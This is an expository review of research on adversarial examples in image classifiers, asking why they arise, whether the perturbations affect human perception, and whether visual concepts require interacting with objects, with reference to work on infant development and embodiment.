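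Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. They controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was absent, since features that rarely occur together can share units more easily. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. Robustness improved temporarily when pairs of features took opposite ends of the same direction, as the handle and fur do in the example above, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and the features of an ordinary network interfered with each other about twice as much as those of a robust one.

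Their evidence from ResNet-18, a real image classifier, is less direct because nobody can yet set or exactly measure the amount of superposition in such a network. Gorton and Lewis instead trained a second program to reconstruct the network's internal activity from a small number of features. This was easier for more robust networks, as they would expect if those networks had less superposition. Strong attacks also activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images in the network's last stage, though a simpler one-step attack barely changed the number. These findings are consistent with superposition being an important cause of the vulnerability, but can't show how much of it superposition explains.

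*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) used an artificial task in which the team could calculate the right answer after any perturbation. Each input contained evidence for several categories, and the correct answer was the category with the most evidence. When a network had to fit seven categories into two internal units, the attacks that a program found were almost the same as those the team had predicted from the interference between categories. When there were as many units as categories, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack. This network was also linear, so linear behaviour alone does not make a classifier vulnerable.

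The team used the same task to show why perturbations transfer. They trained networks from different random starting weights and varied which categories tended to have evidence at the same time.

| Relationship between categories in the training data | Perturbations that transferred |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Categories occurred in pairs | 33% |
| Categories followed a cycle, with neighbours often occurring together | 98% |

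With unrelated categories, each network arranged its features differently. With the cycle, nearly all of them arranged their features the same way, apart from rotations, which do not affect the best perturbation. In this artificial setting, regularities in the data determined how the networks arranged their features, and therefore whether attacks transferred.

The team also trained vision transformers on photographs. An attack that makes a network call a truck a car may also raise the score for "ship" and lower the score for "horse". When the networks had only two units before the final layer, interference between categories predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten units, one for each category, the correlation was only 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Interference in the final layer is therefore not the main explanation for those attacks, although features may interfere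 in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as "a sufficient (though not necessary) condition" for vulnerability.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks also transfer between multimodal models, in tests that predate the models of 2026. Attacks on a model's internal representations transfer much less often than attacks on its input, because models that give similar answers may still have quite different internal representations.

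### How many images a network accepts as a cat

Another explanation starts from the set of all images a network would confidently put in a category, including images no camera would ever take. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the category in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. For most of their networks, it contains every possible image that the network gives a probability above 90 per cent of belonging to the category.

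To sample the set for "cat", the team started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network was confident enough. They then estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances in perpendicular directions, one of their measures is

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If three directions have equal variance, the result is 3. If their variances are 8, 1 and 1, it is about 1.5, because most of the variation is in one direction.

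For an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the set of images it assigns to one category had a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs in one category. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the dimension was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set that extends in nearly every direction comes close to every possible image, so a photograph of a dog is never far from an image the network would call a cat.

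They tested 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. Even for the most robust network, the dimension was about 250, far above that of real photographs. In a few categories with especially low dimensions, such as 80 for "deer" in one network, the sampled images began to look like the right animal. In nearly all the others, they looked like noise. The team concludes that no network will become fully robust until its perceptual manifolds are close in dimension to those of people.

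The correlation between a high dimension and a short distance to the category is informative, but it partly results from the method. The starting images are random noise, which already varies in every direction. If a tiny adjustment makes the network confident, the final images are still mostly noise, so their measured dimension will be high.

The comparison with people is also uneven because Salvatore and colleagues used collections of photographs to represent what people would call a cat, but people also recognise cats in drawings, silhouettes and noisy pictures. The full set of images people would call a cat must be larger than these collections, although it probably doesn't include much pure noise.

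More than a decade of research has made networks more robust to small perturbations. In the March 2026 study, an ordinary network had a robust accuracy of zero under an L∞ budget of 8/255, which allows each number to change by about 0.03. One of the most robust networks reached 71 per cent, so a perturbation of this size could still make it misclassify about three in ten small photographs, even with only ten categories to choose from. Perturbations this small generally don't change what people say they see, although they may affect people in subtler ways.

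### Which explanations compete

Most of these explanations are compatible. Photographs can contain fine patterns that predict the label, a network can store those patterns in overlapping ways, and many small changes can add up when the network's calculations are nearly linear. Gorton and Lewis combine similar ideas to explain the experiment with the wrong labels. They suggest that a perturbation activates many useful features that interfere with one another, which is why a second network can learn from it.

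Researchers disagree about where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's robustness to how the pattern varies in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on whether it interferes with features that affect the answer. The best test would be to change the superposition in a real classifier without changing its training images, and measure its robust accuracy. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that nobody has a way to do this yet.

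Some older explanations conflict more directly with the evidence. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed in 2016 that adversarial examples result from overfitting, in which a network adapts too closely to its training images. That may explain some perturbations, including the kind Nakkiran constructed, but not those from which a new network learned to recognise real deer. Others have proved that, for certain distributions of data, every decision boundary lies close to a large share of the images, so no classifier can be robust. Photographs can't be an extreme case, because adversarially trained networks resist many attacks.

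A shortage of data may also contribute. In a mathematical example by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues, a single training example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number of examples needed for a robust one grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. Ilyas and colleagues consider this compatible with their account, because a network that has to ignore fragile features gets less information from each image.

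### Whether a fragile network lacks concepts

None of these explanations implies that a network has no concepts. An attack shows that fine patterns can change the name a network gives to an image, but the network may still represent the handle or the hollow of a mug. In the experiment by Springer and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 80 per cent of images rebuilt from the features of a slightly robust network, so it had learned more than the most fragile patterns, even though small perturbations could fool it.

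Conversely, a network could resist every small perturbation and still lack a concept of a mug, because robust accuracy, like ordinary accuracy, measures only whether the network names images correctly.

The perceptual manifolds are the strongest reason for doubt, because anyone who confidently called random noise a cat would seem not to understand what a cat is. An image classifier may make this mistake partly because it must assign every image to a category on its list and has no option for "none of these". That explanation works less well for CLIP, which measures how closely a picture matches a phrase. Salvatore and colleagues made noise-like images that matched a phrase with a similarity of at least 0.6, twice the score that real photographs typically get for "an image of a cat". They could do the same for a string of meaningless letters. CLIP's similarity scores are clearly a poor guide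 to meaning for such images, but they could still be useful for real photographs.

The experiments also don't rule out that richer data could help, because a fine pattern that predicts "mug" in still photographs might stop predicting it if the same mug appeared from many sides and in changing light.

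## Whether perturbations made for networks affect people

A perturbation made for one network also changes another network's answers when both rely on the patterns it alters. If people rely on some of the same patterns, it should push their answers in the same direction. Researchers can't compute a perturbation directly for a person, because they would need to know how every connection in the person's brain affects the answer. Instead, they make perturbations for networks, show people the altered images, and check whether people make the same mistakes as the networks.

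### Images shown for a fraction of a second

In the best-known early experiment, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 2018) asked 38 people to classify images as cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. They computed each perturbation against ten convolutional networks at once, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also placed a filter in front of networks to imitate the eye, which loses detail away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations could change each pixel value by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps. People could notice a change of this size, but when they had plenty of time it generally didn't alter what they thought the image showed.

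Each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise. At this speed people make some mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a weak influence on their answers is easier to detect.

A perturbation might cause mistakes just by making the picture harder to see. To check this, the team turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. This keeps the amount of change the same, but the perturbation no longer lines up with the picture. On two networks not used to make the perturbations, the upright ones succeeded between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, while the flipped ones changed fewer than 1.5 per cent of answers.

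People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. This was true of 22 of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 23 of the 32 who judged broccoli and cabbage, and 16 of the 24 who judged spiders and snakes. The evidence was weakest for spiders and snakes.

In another condition, both permitted answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and have to answer "cat" or "dog". In all three groups, people chose the category the perturbation favoured more than half the time. Poor visibility alone would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

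People with unlimited time usually resisted the perturbations, so Elsayed and colleagues suggested that signals sent back from later visual areas to earlier ones might protect them. They also considered that people might still be vulnerable at longer exposures, but to perturbations that can't be found using networks without such signals.

Veerabadran and colleagues later reported that the error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with upright perturbations than with flipped ones. Their brief-viewing experiment has the same perturbation size and the same number of participants in each comparison as the one from 2018, so it appears to be a new analysis of the same data rather than a replication. They also repeated the cat and dog comparison with 50 other people and no time limit. These people made errors on 13.5 per cent of images with upright perturbations and 8.9 per cent with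 flipped ones. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that such large perturbations may hide parts of the picture that people need, such as an animal's face, and that this could explain some of the effect at short exposures too.

### Guessing the network's label

An algorithm can create an adversarial image without starting from a photograph, by building up a pattern until a network confidently assigns it to a category, even though it looks like abstract art or television static. The researchers who made a well-known set of these "fooling images" described some of them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes".

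Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested that description by asking people to "think like a machine" and guess the network's label. One image was a golden blob that AlexNet had labelled "bagel". Given a choice between the network's label and a label taken at random from another image, people picked the network's label 74 per cent of the time. They also tended to prefer it to the network's second-ranked label, which for the blob was "pretzel". In one version, the instructions didn't mention a machine and just asked what the picture was.

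Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than they would have by guessing. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate the average agreement for every experiment.

| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
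| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Network's label out of 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Matching one of eight static-like images to a label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Second reading of an altered digit | 89% | 16% | 11% |

Many people can agree with a network more often than chance even if each of them agrees on only a few images. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match the network about once, so anyone who matches it twice scores above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, counted this way, about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would agree with the network. None of the 335 people who chose from 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images.

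Firestone replied in a signed review of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues that the measures are suited to different questions. He compared them to two ways of judging a diet, by the share of dieters who lose weight and by the average weight they lose. If 95 per cent of dieters lose something, the diet has some effect, even if the loss is small. He is right that the original data refute the claim that all these images are unrecognisable. But an average of 10 per cent is weak evidence that people and networks recognise objects in a similar way.

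Much of the agreement came from a few images. One image that AlexNet labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence. Others share only a colour or a curve with the category, which is enough for people to rule out most random alternatives. Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the random alternatives with closer ones. For a fluorescent orange curve that a network had labelled "volcano", they offered lighter, missile and table lamp, which can all contain a similar shape. Across ten images, average agreement was 49.8 per cent with random alternatives and 28.5 per cent with the closer ones, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

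The choice of image was just as important. For each category, the team took the fooling images that people had judged most and least like that category. People agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, although the network's confidence was the same for both. The team also made new static-like images that fooled AlexNet or ResNet-18, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

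Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way, because it would be unfair to expect people to agree with a network if other networks didn't. Two networks chosen at random agreed on more than 90 per cent of these images, but a network and a person agreed on only about 10 per cent when the alternative labels were close.

That last figure is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because the researchers had picked alternatives they thought fit the picture, and people evidently found some of these more suitable than the network's label. This makes the exact percentages hard to interpret. But the networks had all the same labels available and still assigned high confidence to a different one, so their classifications must have depended on something other than the resemblances people noticed.

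### Choosing between two almost identical pictures

Fooling images are a poor guide to how people respond to a small change in an ordinary photograph. When someone looks at a perturbed photograph of an elephant, the elephant is so obvious that faint evidence for a clock is unlikely to affect her answer. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by showing people two versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. Both versions showed the same object, so only the perturbations could give people a consistent reason to prefer one.

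| The two versions | Question | People | Choices above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph of a cat, made more cat-like and less cat-like to networks | Which is more like a cat? | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| A photograph of something else with a perturbation towards "cat", and with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more like a cat? | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| A photograph of something else with a perturbation towards "cat", and with one towards "truck" | Which is more like a cat, or more like a truck? | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

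The team used several categories, and the table shows one for each experiment. The perturbations were smaller than those in the brief-viewing experiment, with limits of 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness steps. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent confidence intervals for how often people chose the version that networks favoured, minus 50 per cent.

Each design has a weakness that another avoids. In the first, the perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like simply by sharpening the picture. The second uses a mirrored perturbation, which makes the same changes in different places, where they may be less noticeable. A further test confirmed that the unmirrored version looked more distorted, though people did not seem to be choosing on that basis. In the third, people answer a strange question, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, but the same pair can be shown with either question.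 If people simply preferred the clearer or more distorted picture, they would choose the same one both times, but their choices changed with the question.

At the smallest limit, 2 brightness steps, people in the third experiment made the predicted choice 52 per cent of the time. Someone who flipped a coin 100 times would often get 52 heads, but in 10,000 independent flips the share of heads nearly always falls between 49 and 51 per cent, so 52 per cent would be strong evidence of a bias. The reliability of such a small effect therefore comes from the number of people and choices. The effect also appeared separately for all four categories, or pairs of categories, in each experiment, and it grew as the perturbations got larger. The results across the photographs gave no sign that a few unusual ones were responsible for the effect.

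A network that had not helped to make the perturbations gave the predicted answer 85.3 per cent of the time at the same limit. If the perturbation completely determined some choices and the rest were coin flips, a score of 52 per cent would mean that it determined 4 choices in 100, and a score of 85.3 per cent that it determined about 71. Some people may have paid too little attention, which would bring their score closer to 50 per cent, but Veerabadran and colleagues regard this as a minor factor.

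Even the 4 in 100 overstates the effect in everyday conditions, because the experiment removed every other reason for choosing one image over the other. When people had to classify a single perturbed image, they made relatively few mistakes at the largest limit of 16 steps. A perturbation that makes a network switch from "elephant" to "clock" makes a person, at most, very slightly more likely to pick that elephant as the more clock-like of two. Photographs that produced a larger bias in a network also tended to produce a larger bias in people, but the correlations were weak, from 0.13 to 0.29.

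### Perturbations that follow edges

Veerabadran and colleagues then asked whether some networks produce perturbations that affect people more. They compared a convolutional network with an attention-based one, both trained on the same data and about 86 per cent accurate on ImageNet. On cue-conflict images, the attention network had a slightly stronger shape bias, 46.9 per cent compared with 41.7 per cent.

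In separate tests, people made the predicted choice 52.5 per cent of the time with perturbations from the attention network and 51.5 per cent with those from the convolutional network, which is not a clear difference. When 396 people compared the two kinds directly, they showed a much clearer preference for the attention network's. When asked which picture was more like a cat, for instance, they chose the attention network's version 60 to 63 per cent of the time.

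The attention network's perturbations tended to follow edges already in the photograph, and people were more likely to prefer a version when its perturbation contained stronger edges. This suggests that perturbations affect people more when the perturbations alter an object's shape. But this evidence is indirect, because the correlation between edge strength and preference was only 0.16, and the two networks differed in more than their shape bias.

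### Larger changes made with robust networks

Adversarial training makes networks rely less on fragile patterns, so a perturbation has to change something more substantial to fool them. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, 2023) tested whether such perturbations also affect people more. They altered photographs using an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained versions. They then showed the images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each, with no visual noise afterwards, and asked them to choose from nine animal categories.

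With an L2 budget of 30, perturbations from the ordinary network had little effect. With perturbations from the most effective robust network, about 90 per cent of people's answers differed from the original animal. When the team targeted a particular new animal, people named it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by guessing. When the team started from arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media, people named the target 55 per cent of the time.

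The changes made with the robust network affected people because they were in directions to which human vision is unusually sensitive. Random changes of the same size raised people's error rate only from 11.6 to 13.4 per cent, according to the supplement to the published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Partly blending in a photograph of the new animal, within the same size limit, did not work either.

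But these changes differ from the perturbations that first attracted attention. Gaziv and colleagues note on their project page that studies of adversarial attacks typically use budgets of 3 or less, and that the median distance between two natural images is about 130. Spread evenly over the image, a budget of 3 changes each pixel value by about 2 brightness steps out of 255, and a budget of 30 by about 20. At the larger budget, perturbations made with a robust network can add features that people recognise, such as parts of the new animal.

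The effect also lasted with longer viewing. In a test with a budget of 20, it was about as strong at 800 milliseconds as at 200. Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as a mistake only on the assumption that someone with unlimited time would still see the original category. That assumption may not hold for many of the images from the robust network. If a dog has gained enough of a bird's features that people keep seeing a bird, "bird" is arguably a reasonable answer for both a person and a network.

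The experiment therefore supports the claim that robust networks use some of the same features as people more strongly than the claim that faint patterns can fool people. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the brain in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, using changes to images to control the activity of groups of neurons.

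Even for the best robust network, people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as another network of the same kind did before their answers changed equally often. More adversarial training did not remove this difference. Perturbations made for a version trained with a budget of 10 changed people's answers less effectively than those made for a version trained with a budget of 3.

### Whether robust networks categorise as people do

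Perturbations from a robust network may affect people even if the network doesn't divide images into categories much as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether the categories match, using images on which robust networks disagree. They used a separate image-generating network to search for pictures that one robust classifier would label "lion", for example, and another would label "race car". Because the generator had learned from photographs, the pictures contained object-like forms instead of noise.

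The team made 1,008 of these images using four robust classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each image.

| Comparison | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Four robust networks with people, on images made to divide them | 49–51% |
| The same four with people, on images made to divide the other networks | 65–72% |
| Seventeen other robust networks with people, on all the images | 67% |
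| One person with another, on all the images | 81% |

Part of the poor result in the first row follows from the design. On every image, two networks gave opposite answers and each person had to agree with one of them, so the average over the four networks was bound to be 50 per cent. All four were very close to that average, which is the informative result. In simulations by Reznik and colleagues, a network that judged the images as people do reached about 86 to 88 per cent on its own images, while the others scored lower. No real network came close to that. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the four networks matched them between 45 and 55 per cent of the time.

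The 17 other networks are a fairer comparison, because the team had not used them to make the images. They agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with each other, and the more robust ones agreed with people no more often than the rest. This comparison still favours people somewhat, because the images came from a search for disagreements between robust networks, and nobody can search for disagreements between people in the same way.

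These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training directly constrains a network's responses only to images within a small distance of its training photographs. Two networks can therefore both resist small perturbations and still have quite different boundaries between lions and race cars.

Images near a network's decision boundary can also be ambiguous to people. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated nearly 20,000 handwritten digits that made networks uncertain or led them to give different answers, and analysed 116,715 answers from 246 people. For about 80 per cent of the images, at least four in five answers were one of the two digits the team had intended, although one of the two often dominated. But the uncertainty of one network, a VGG, was at first almost unrelated to how divided people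 were, with a correlation of 0.08. After the team trained it further on people's answers, the correlation was 0.74.

A broader comparison also gives little support to the idea that more robust networks are more like people. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, measured the robustness of 118 networks and compared it with their scores on 106 tests. The tests measure how well a network predicts neural activity in primates, how closely its answers match people's, or how well it performs tasks such as recognising distorted images.

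Networks' average scores for predicting neural activity explained at most 13 per cent of the variation in their robustness, a correlation of about 0.36. Their average scores for matching people's behaviour explained 7 per cent under the weakest attack and had no statistically clear relationship with robustness under the stronger ones. On several individual behavioural tests, the networks that did better tended to be less robust.

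The tests most closely linked to robustness included cue-conflict tests scored by shape and tests of how well networks predict the responses of early visual areas to textures. The link with shape fits the finding that people respond more to perturbations that follow edges. However, with 106 tests some strong correlations could arise by chance, and comparing existing networks can't show whether preferring shape makes a network robust. The attacks were also very weak, limited to at most one brightness step.

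### Why the effect on people is so small

People's choices between nearly identical pictures are good evidence that they are sensitive to some of the patterns that fool networks. This fits the argument by Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations contain real information about categories. It also weakens the simple contrast that people use concepts while networks use statistical patterns, because the people in these experiments had concepts of cats and trucks and faint patterns still influenced their choices.

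People and networks can also be sensitive to the same perturbations without having similar architectures. Perturbations from the attention network affected people at least as much as those from the convolutional one, even though attention is unlike the mostly local connections in the visual system. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks have both become sensitive to subtle regularities in natural images. That is plausible, but their experiments did not vary what the people or the networks had learned from.

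It is unclear why people give these patterns so little weight. Veerabadran and colleagues list four differences between people and networks that might explain it. People learn from surroundings richer than collections of photographs, and they use vision for many purposes besides naming things. They represent scenes as separate objects in three dimensions, and their visual areas send signals backwards as well as forwards. Experiments on networks offer some support for each explanation. For example, networks become more robust when they train on more images or learn several tasks at once.

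Only some of these explanations concern experience, and the experiments on people cannot separate them, because every participant was an adult with both a human brain and normal experience of the world. The experiments may also underestimate how vulnerable people are. Gaziv and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, because networks can only imperfectly predict which changes would affect human vision most.

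## Arguments on whether visual concepts need interaction with objects

There are four main explanations of why people generalise better than image classifiers, and they predict different results from experiments that change one factor at a time.

| Explanation | Why people would generalise better | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics and objective of training | People see more varied scenes and use sight for more than naming things | A passive network with similar data and tasks would generalise as people do |
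| Self-generated action | People cause many of the changes they see | Of two learners that receive the same images, the one that causes them would learn more |
| Structure present before learning | People are born with a brain suited to perceiving objects | Infants and newborn animals would perceive objects before they had the experience to learn how |
| Language and culture | Words direct attention to what the members of a category share | Recognition would change as children learn words, and would differ between speakers of different languages |

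Several of these claims could be true at once. They are also easy to confuse, because acting and talking both change what a learner sees and what it must do with that information.

### Perceiving what objects afford

In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book on visual perception, the psychologist James Gibson argued that people mainly see what they can do with things. He called these possibilities affordances. A surface affords sitting if it is level, flat, rigid, large enough and about knee-high, whatever its colour or texture. Knee-high is lower for a child than for an adult, so the same ledge can be a seat for one and not for the other. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, because the larger cube is wider than the span of the hand.

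An image classifier usually has to produce one name per photograph, whereas people, as Gibson pointed out, can see that a stone could be a paperweight, a hammer or a missile without classifying it. A network that learns to name stools can rely on wood grain if most of the stools in its photographs are wooden, but wood grain is much less useful to a learner that has to find somewhere to sit. People's preference for shape might therefore come from using objects, since shape matters for most of what they do with them. Texture also matters for some purposes, such as telling ice from dry ground.

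Gibson's theory gives less support to the claim that people have to learn by handling objects. He held that the light reaching the eye already contains the information about what a surface affords, so people don't first need to associate how a cube feels with how it looks. He also thought that people usually perceive basic affordances without much learning. A camera carried through the same room would receive much the same light. It has no body, and whether an object is graspable depends on the size of the hand, but a designer could label training images by whether a person can grasp the object. Affordances are therefore a better argument for changing what networks are trained to do than for having them learn by acting.

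Glass is hard to recognise by vision alone. Gibson describes experiments in which a sturdy sheet of glass extended over a drop. Many crawling infants patted the glass but would not move onto it, because it looked like empty air. Adults sometimes make the opposite error and walk into a closed glass door.

### Learning from one's own movements

Touch can correct errors of this kind. Smith and Gasser (2005) argue in *The Development of Embodied Cognition* that intelligence emerges from an agent's interaction with its surroundings, a claim they call the embodiment hypothesis. When an infant turns an apple over, its look and feel change together. Each sense can then provide a training signal for the other without a teacher, much like self-supervised learning with touch as one of the two views.

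Smith and Gasser's clearest example involves a toy under a transparent box that is open on one side. Nine-month-olds tend to reach straight for the toy and hit the plastic, and they do better when the box is opaque. Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave eight-month-olds either transparent or opaque buckets to play with at home. A month later, the infants who had played with transparent buckets quickly found the opening in the transparent box, while the others failed. This is good evidence that experience of transparent things helps, although the study was an unpublished manuscript when Smith and Gasser described it. It doesn't show that the infants had to handle the buckets themselves, because the comparison group had no transparent buckets. Testing that would require a group that only watched a parent reach into a transparent bucket.

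Moving around also seems to help infants learn to search for hidden objects. In one task, an experimenter hides a toy several times at place A and then, while the infant watches, hides it at place B. Infants of 8 to 10 months tend to reach for A again, but they stop making this error at around the time they begin to crawl. Researchers also put younger infants in walkers, which let them get around by themselves three or four months early, and these infants learned to search correctly sooner. This is stronger evidence than the timing of crawling alone, since crawling infants may just be more mature. But Smith and Gasser attribute the benefit to new patterns of experience in space and time, and an infant carried through the same rooms might get many of those too.

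### Concepts as simulations

Lawrence Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, proposed that a concept is a simulator, meaning the knowledge and processes that let someone represent things of a given kind when they are absent. When someone walks around a car, looks under the bonnet and sits inside, she stores memories of what she notices, organised by where each part is. She can then anticipate how the front will look before she reaches it. She also remembers how the pedal felt when she pressed it and how the engine roared in response. Memories of many cars combine into a general ability to simulate cars. On this theory, she recognises a new object as a car if her simulator can produce a good enough match to it.

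This would explain how people can use one stored representation both to name an object and to make inferences about it. Someone who sees a mug from directly below could simulate the hidden side, then name the mug and expect it to hold coffee. Simulation presumably takes time, which would fit the finding that people need more than 40 milliseconds to recognise many rotated objects, though other explanations also fit.

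How much a simulator depends on action probably varies with the object. Barsalou cites studies in which damage to visual areas of the brain impaired people's knowledge of birds, and damage to areas for movement and touch impaired their knowledge of tools. Most people learn about wild birds by watching them or hearing about them, so a passive learner could in principle acquire most of the same concept. It would have more trouble learning the concept of a hammer if part of that concept is how a hammer feels to swing.

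In one experiment, adults pressed a button to confirm that a picture showed a pitcher, and they responded faster when the button was on the same side as the handle. Seeing the handle apparently prepares the hand to reach for it, even when the task is only to recognise the pitcher. But this shows only that recognition and action are connected in adults who can already do both, and they might recognise pitchers just as well without that connection.

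Researchers still disagree about how central simulations are to concepts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a compromise in which abstract symbols with no sensory content are central and simulations are peripheral. If that is right, someone could have a concept of a hammer without ever having held one, and experience with hammers would only enrich it.

### Principles of object perception in early infancy

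The main alternative is that people start life already prepared to perceive objects. Elizabeth Spelke (1990), in *Principles of Object Perception*, studied infants because they have not yet learned what most kinds of object look like, so they can't find an object's edges by recognising it. She proposed that they follow four principles, which reflect how solid things move:

- Cohesion: two points belong to the same object only if a connected surface joins them.
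- Boundedness: two points belong to different objects only if no connected surface joins them.
- Rigidity: objects keep their shape as they move, whenever the scene allows that interpretation.
- No action at a distance: objects that are apart move independently.

A later version by Spelke (1994) included continuity, the principle that a moving object follows exactly one connected path through space and time.

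In *Gestalt relations and object perception*, Spelke, Breinlinger and colleagues showed four-month-olds the top and bottom of an object while a screen hid its middle. When the two ends moved together, the infants' looking times suggested that they saw one connected object. Infants did not seem to use similar colours, smooth alignment or regular form to tell where one object ended and its neighbour began. Yet a network trained on photographs is given these kinds of cue and no examples of movement.

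Infants have some of this knowledge before they can handle objects well. According to *Origins of Mind*, a set of university lecture notes, experiments on where infants look suggest that they know where a hidden object is by four months, and perhaps by two and a half, but they don't search for hidden objects until after seven months. Smith and Gasser put the start of reaching at three or four months, so infants are very unlikely to have learned this by handling objects. But they had already spent months watching things move and controlling their own eyes and heads. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence that this knowledge doesn't require handling objects than that it is inborn.

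It is also unclear what the infants know. Kellman and Spelke (1983) suggested two reasons why people see surfaces that move together as connected. The visual system may prefer the simplest arrangement, or people may know that objects rarely affect each other from a distance. The principles also leave a great deal to learn. Spelke and von Hofsten (1986) note that young infants don't seem to expect an unsupported object to fall. Mugs and bowls fit all the principles equally well, so a child couldn't use the principles to recognise something as a mug, though they could help her work out which parts of a scene belong to it, which would make its shape easier to learn.

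This account is more compatible with Barsalou's than it may seem, because he thinks strong genetic constraints almost certainly guide how people build simulators. He cites work by Spelke, among others.

### What words could teach

Smith and Gasser emphasise the body, but they also think that language profoundly changes a child. In their account, she first learns that particular things are called "ball" or "cup", then that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped. From many such names she learns a more general rule, that solid manufactured things with the same name usually have the same shape. That rule would explain why young children extend an invented name such as "dax" by shape. Teaching children these regularities helped them learn words faster, and neural networks learned similar regularities in simulations.

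This could explain part of the human shape bias even if handling objects plays no role. It can't explain all of it, because infants can group objects by silhouette before they understand their first word, at about ten months. If language shapes visual concepts, speakers of different languages should have different concepts. Barsalou (2023) accepts that they do to some extent, and that the way the brain's perception and action systems ground concepts depends partly on the language someone speaks.

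### Statistical patterns and concepts

All of these writers can accept both concepts and statistical learning. Smith and Gasser credit the child with "sophisticated statistical learning abilities", and a simulator in Barsalou's theory builds up from many encounters with similar things. It is more useful to distinguish patterns that hold when circumstances change from patterns that don't than to distinguish concepts from statistics. For example, a mug taken out of the kitchen is still hollow but no longer next to a kettle.

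Past examples alone can't show which patterns will last. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with an invented word, "grue", which means green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date fits both "green" and "grue", but the two words lead to different expectations afterwards. Willard Quine replied that people find some properties more natural than others because tracking them helped their ancestors survive. If so, people's preference for shape may be partly inherited. Goodman's puzzle also means that better training data can't be the whole explanation, because any learner needs some inductive bias to go beyond its examples.

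### When a network's answer is a mistake

Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, applies this puzzle to the non-robust features that perturbations exploit. Some researchers regarded these features as noise, and others as real patterns in the data. Buckner suggests that some of them are artefacts, systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world.

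His simplest example is the Doppler effect. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a naive listener might conclude that the horn itself had changed. The pattern is reliable, and weather forecasters use Doppler shifts to estimate speed, but it misleads the listener about the horn. Ilyas and colleagues' experiment with wrong labels therefore can't settle the matter, because artefacts like this can also help predict the labels of new photographs.

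Other patterns may be real but invisible to people. Many animals have four types of colour-detecting cell in the eye, while most people have three. A bird's plumage can have strong contrasts that matter to other birds but that people can't see. A network might likewise detect a real difference between cats and dogs that human vision misses.

Whether a pattern counts as an error can also depend on what it is used for. A program that approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding smooth waves together will overshoot near the jump, however many waves it adds. In a heartbeat recording, the overshoot could help locate the beats, but it would give the wrong voltage to someone calibrating a pacemaker.

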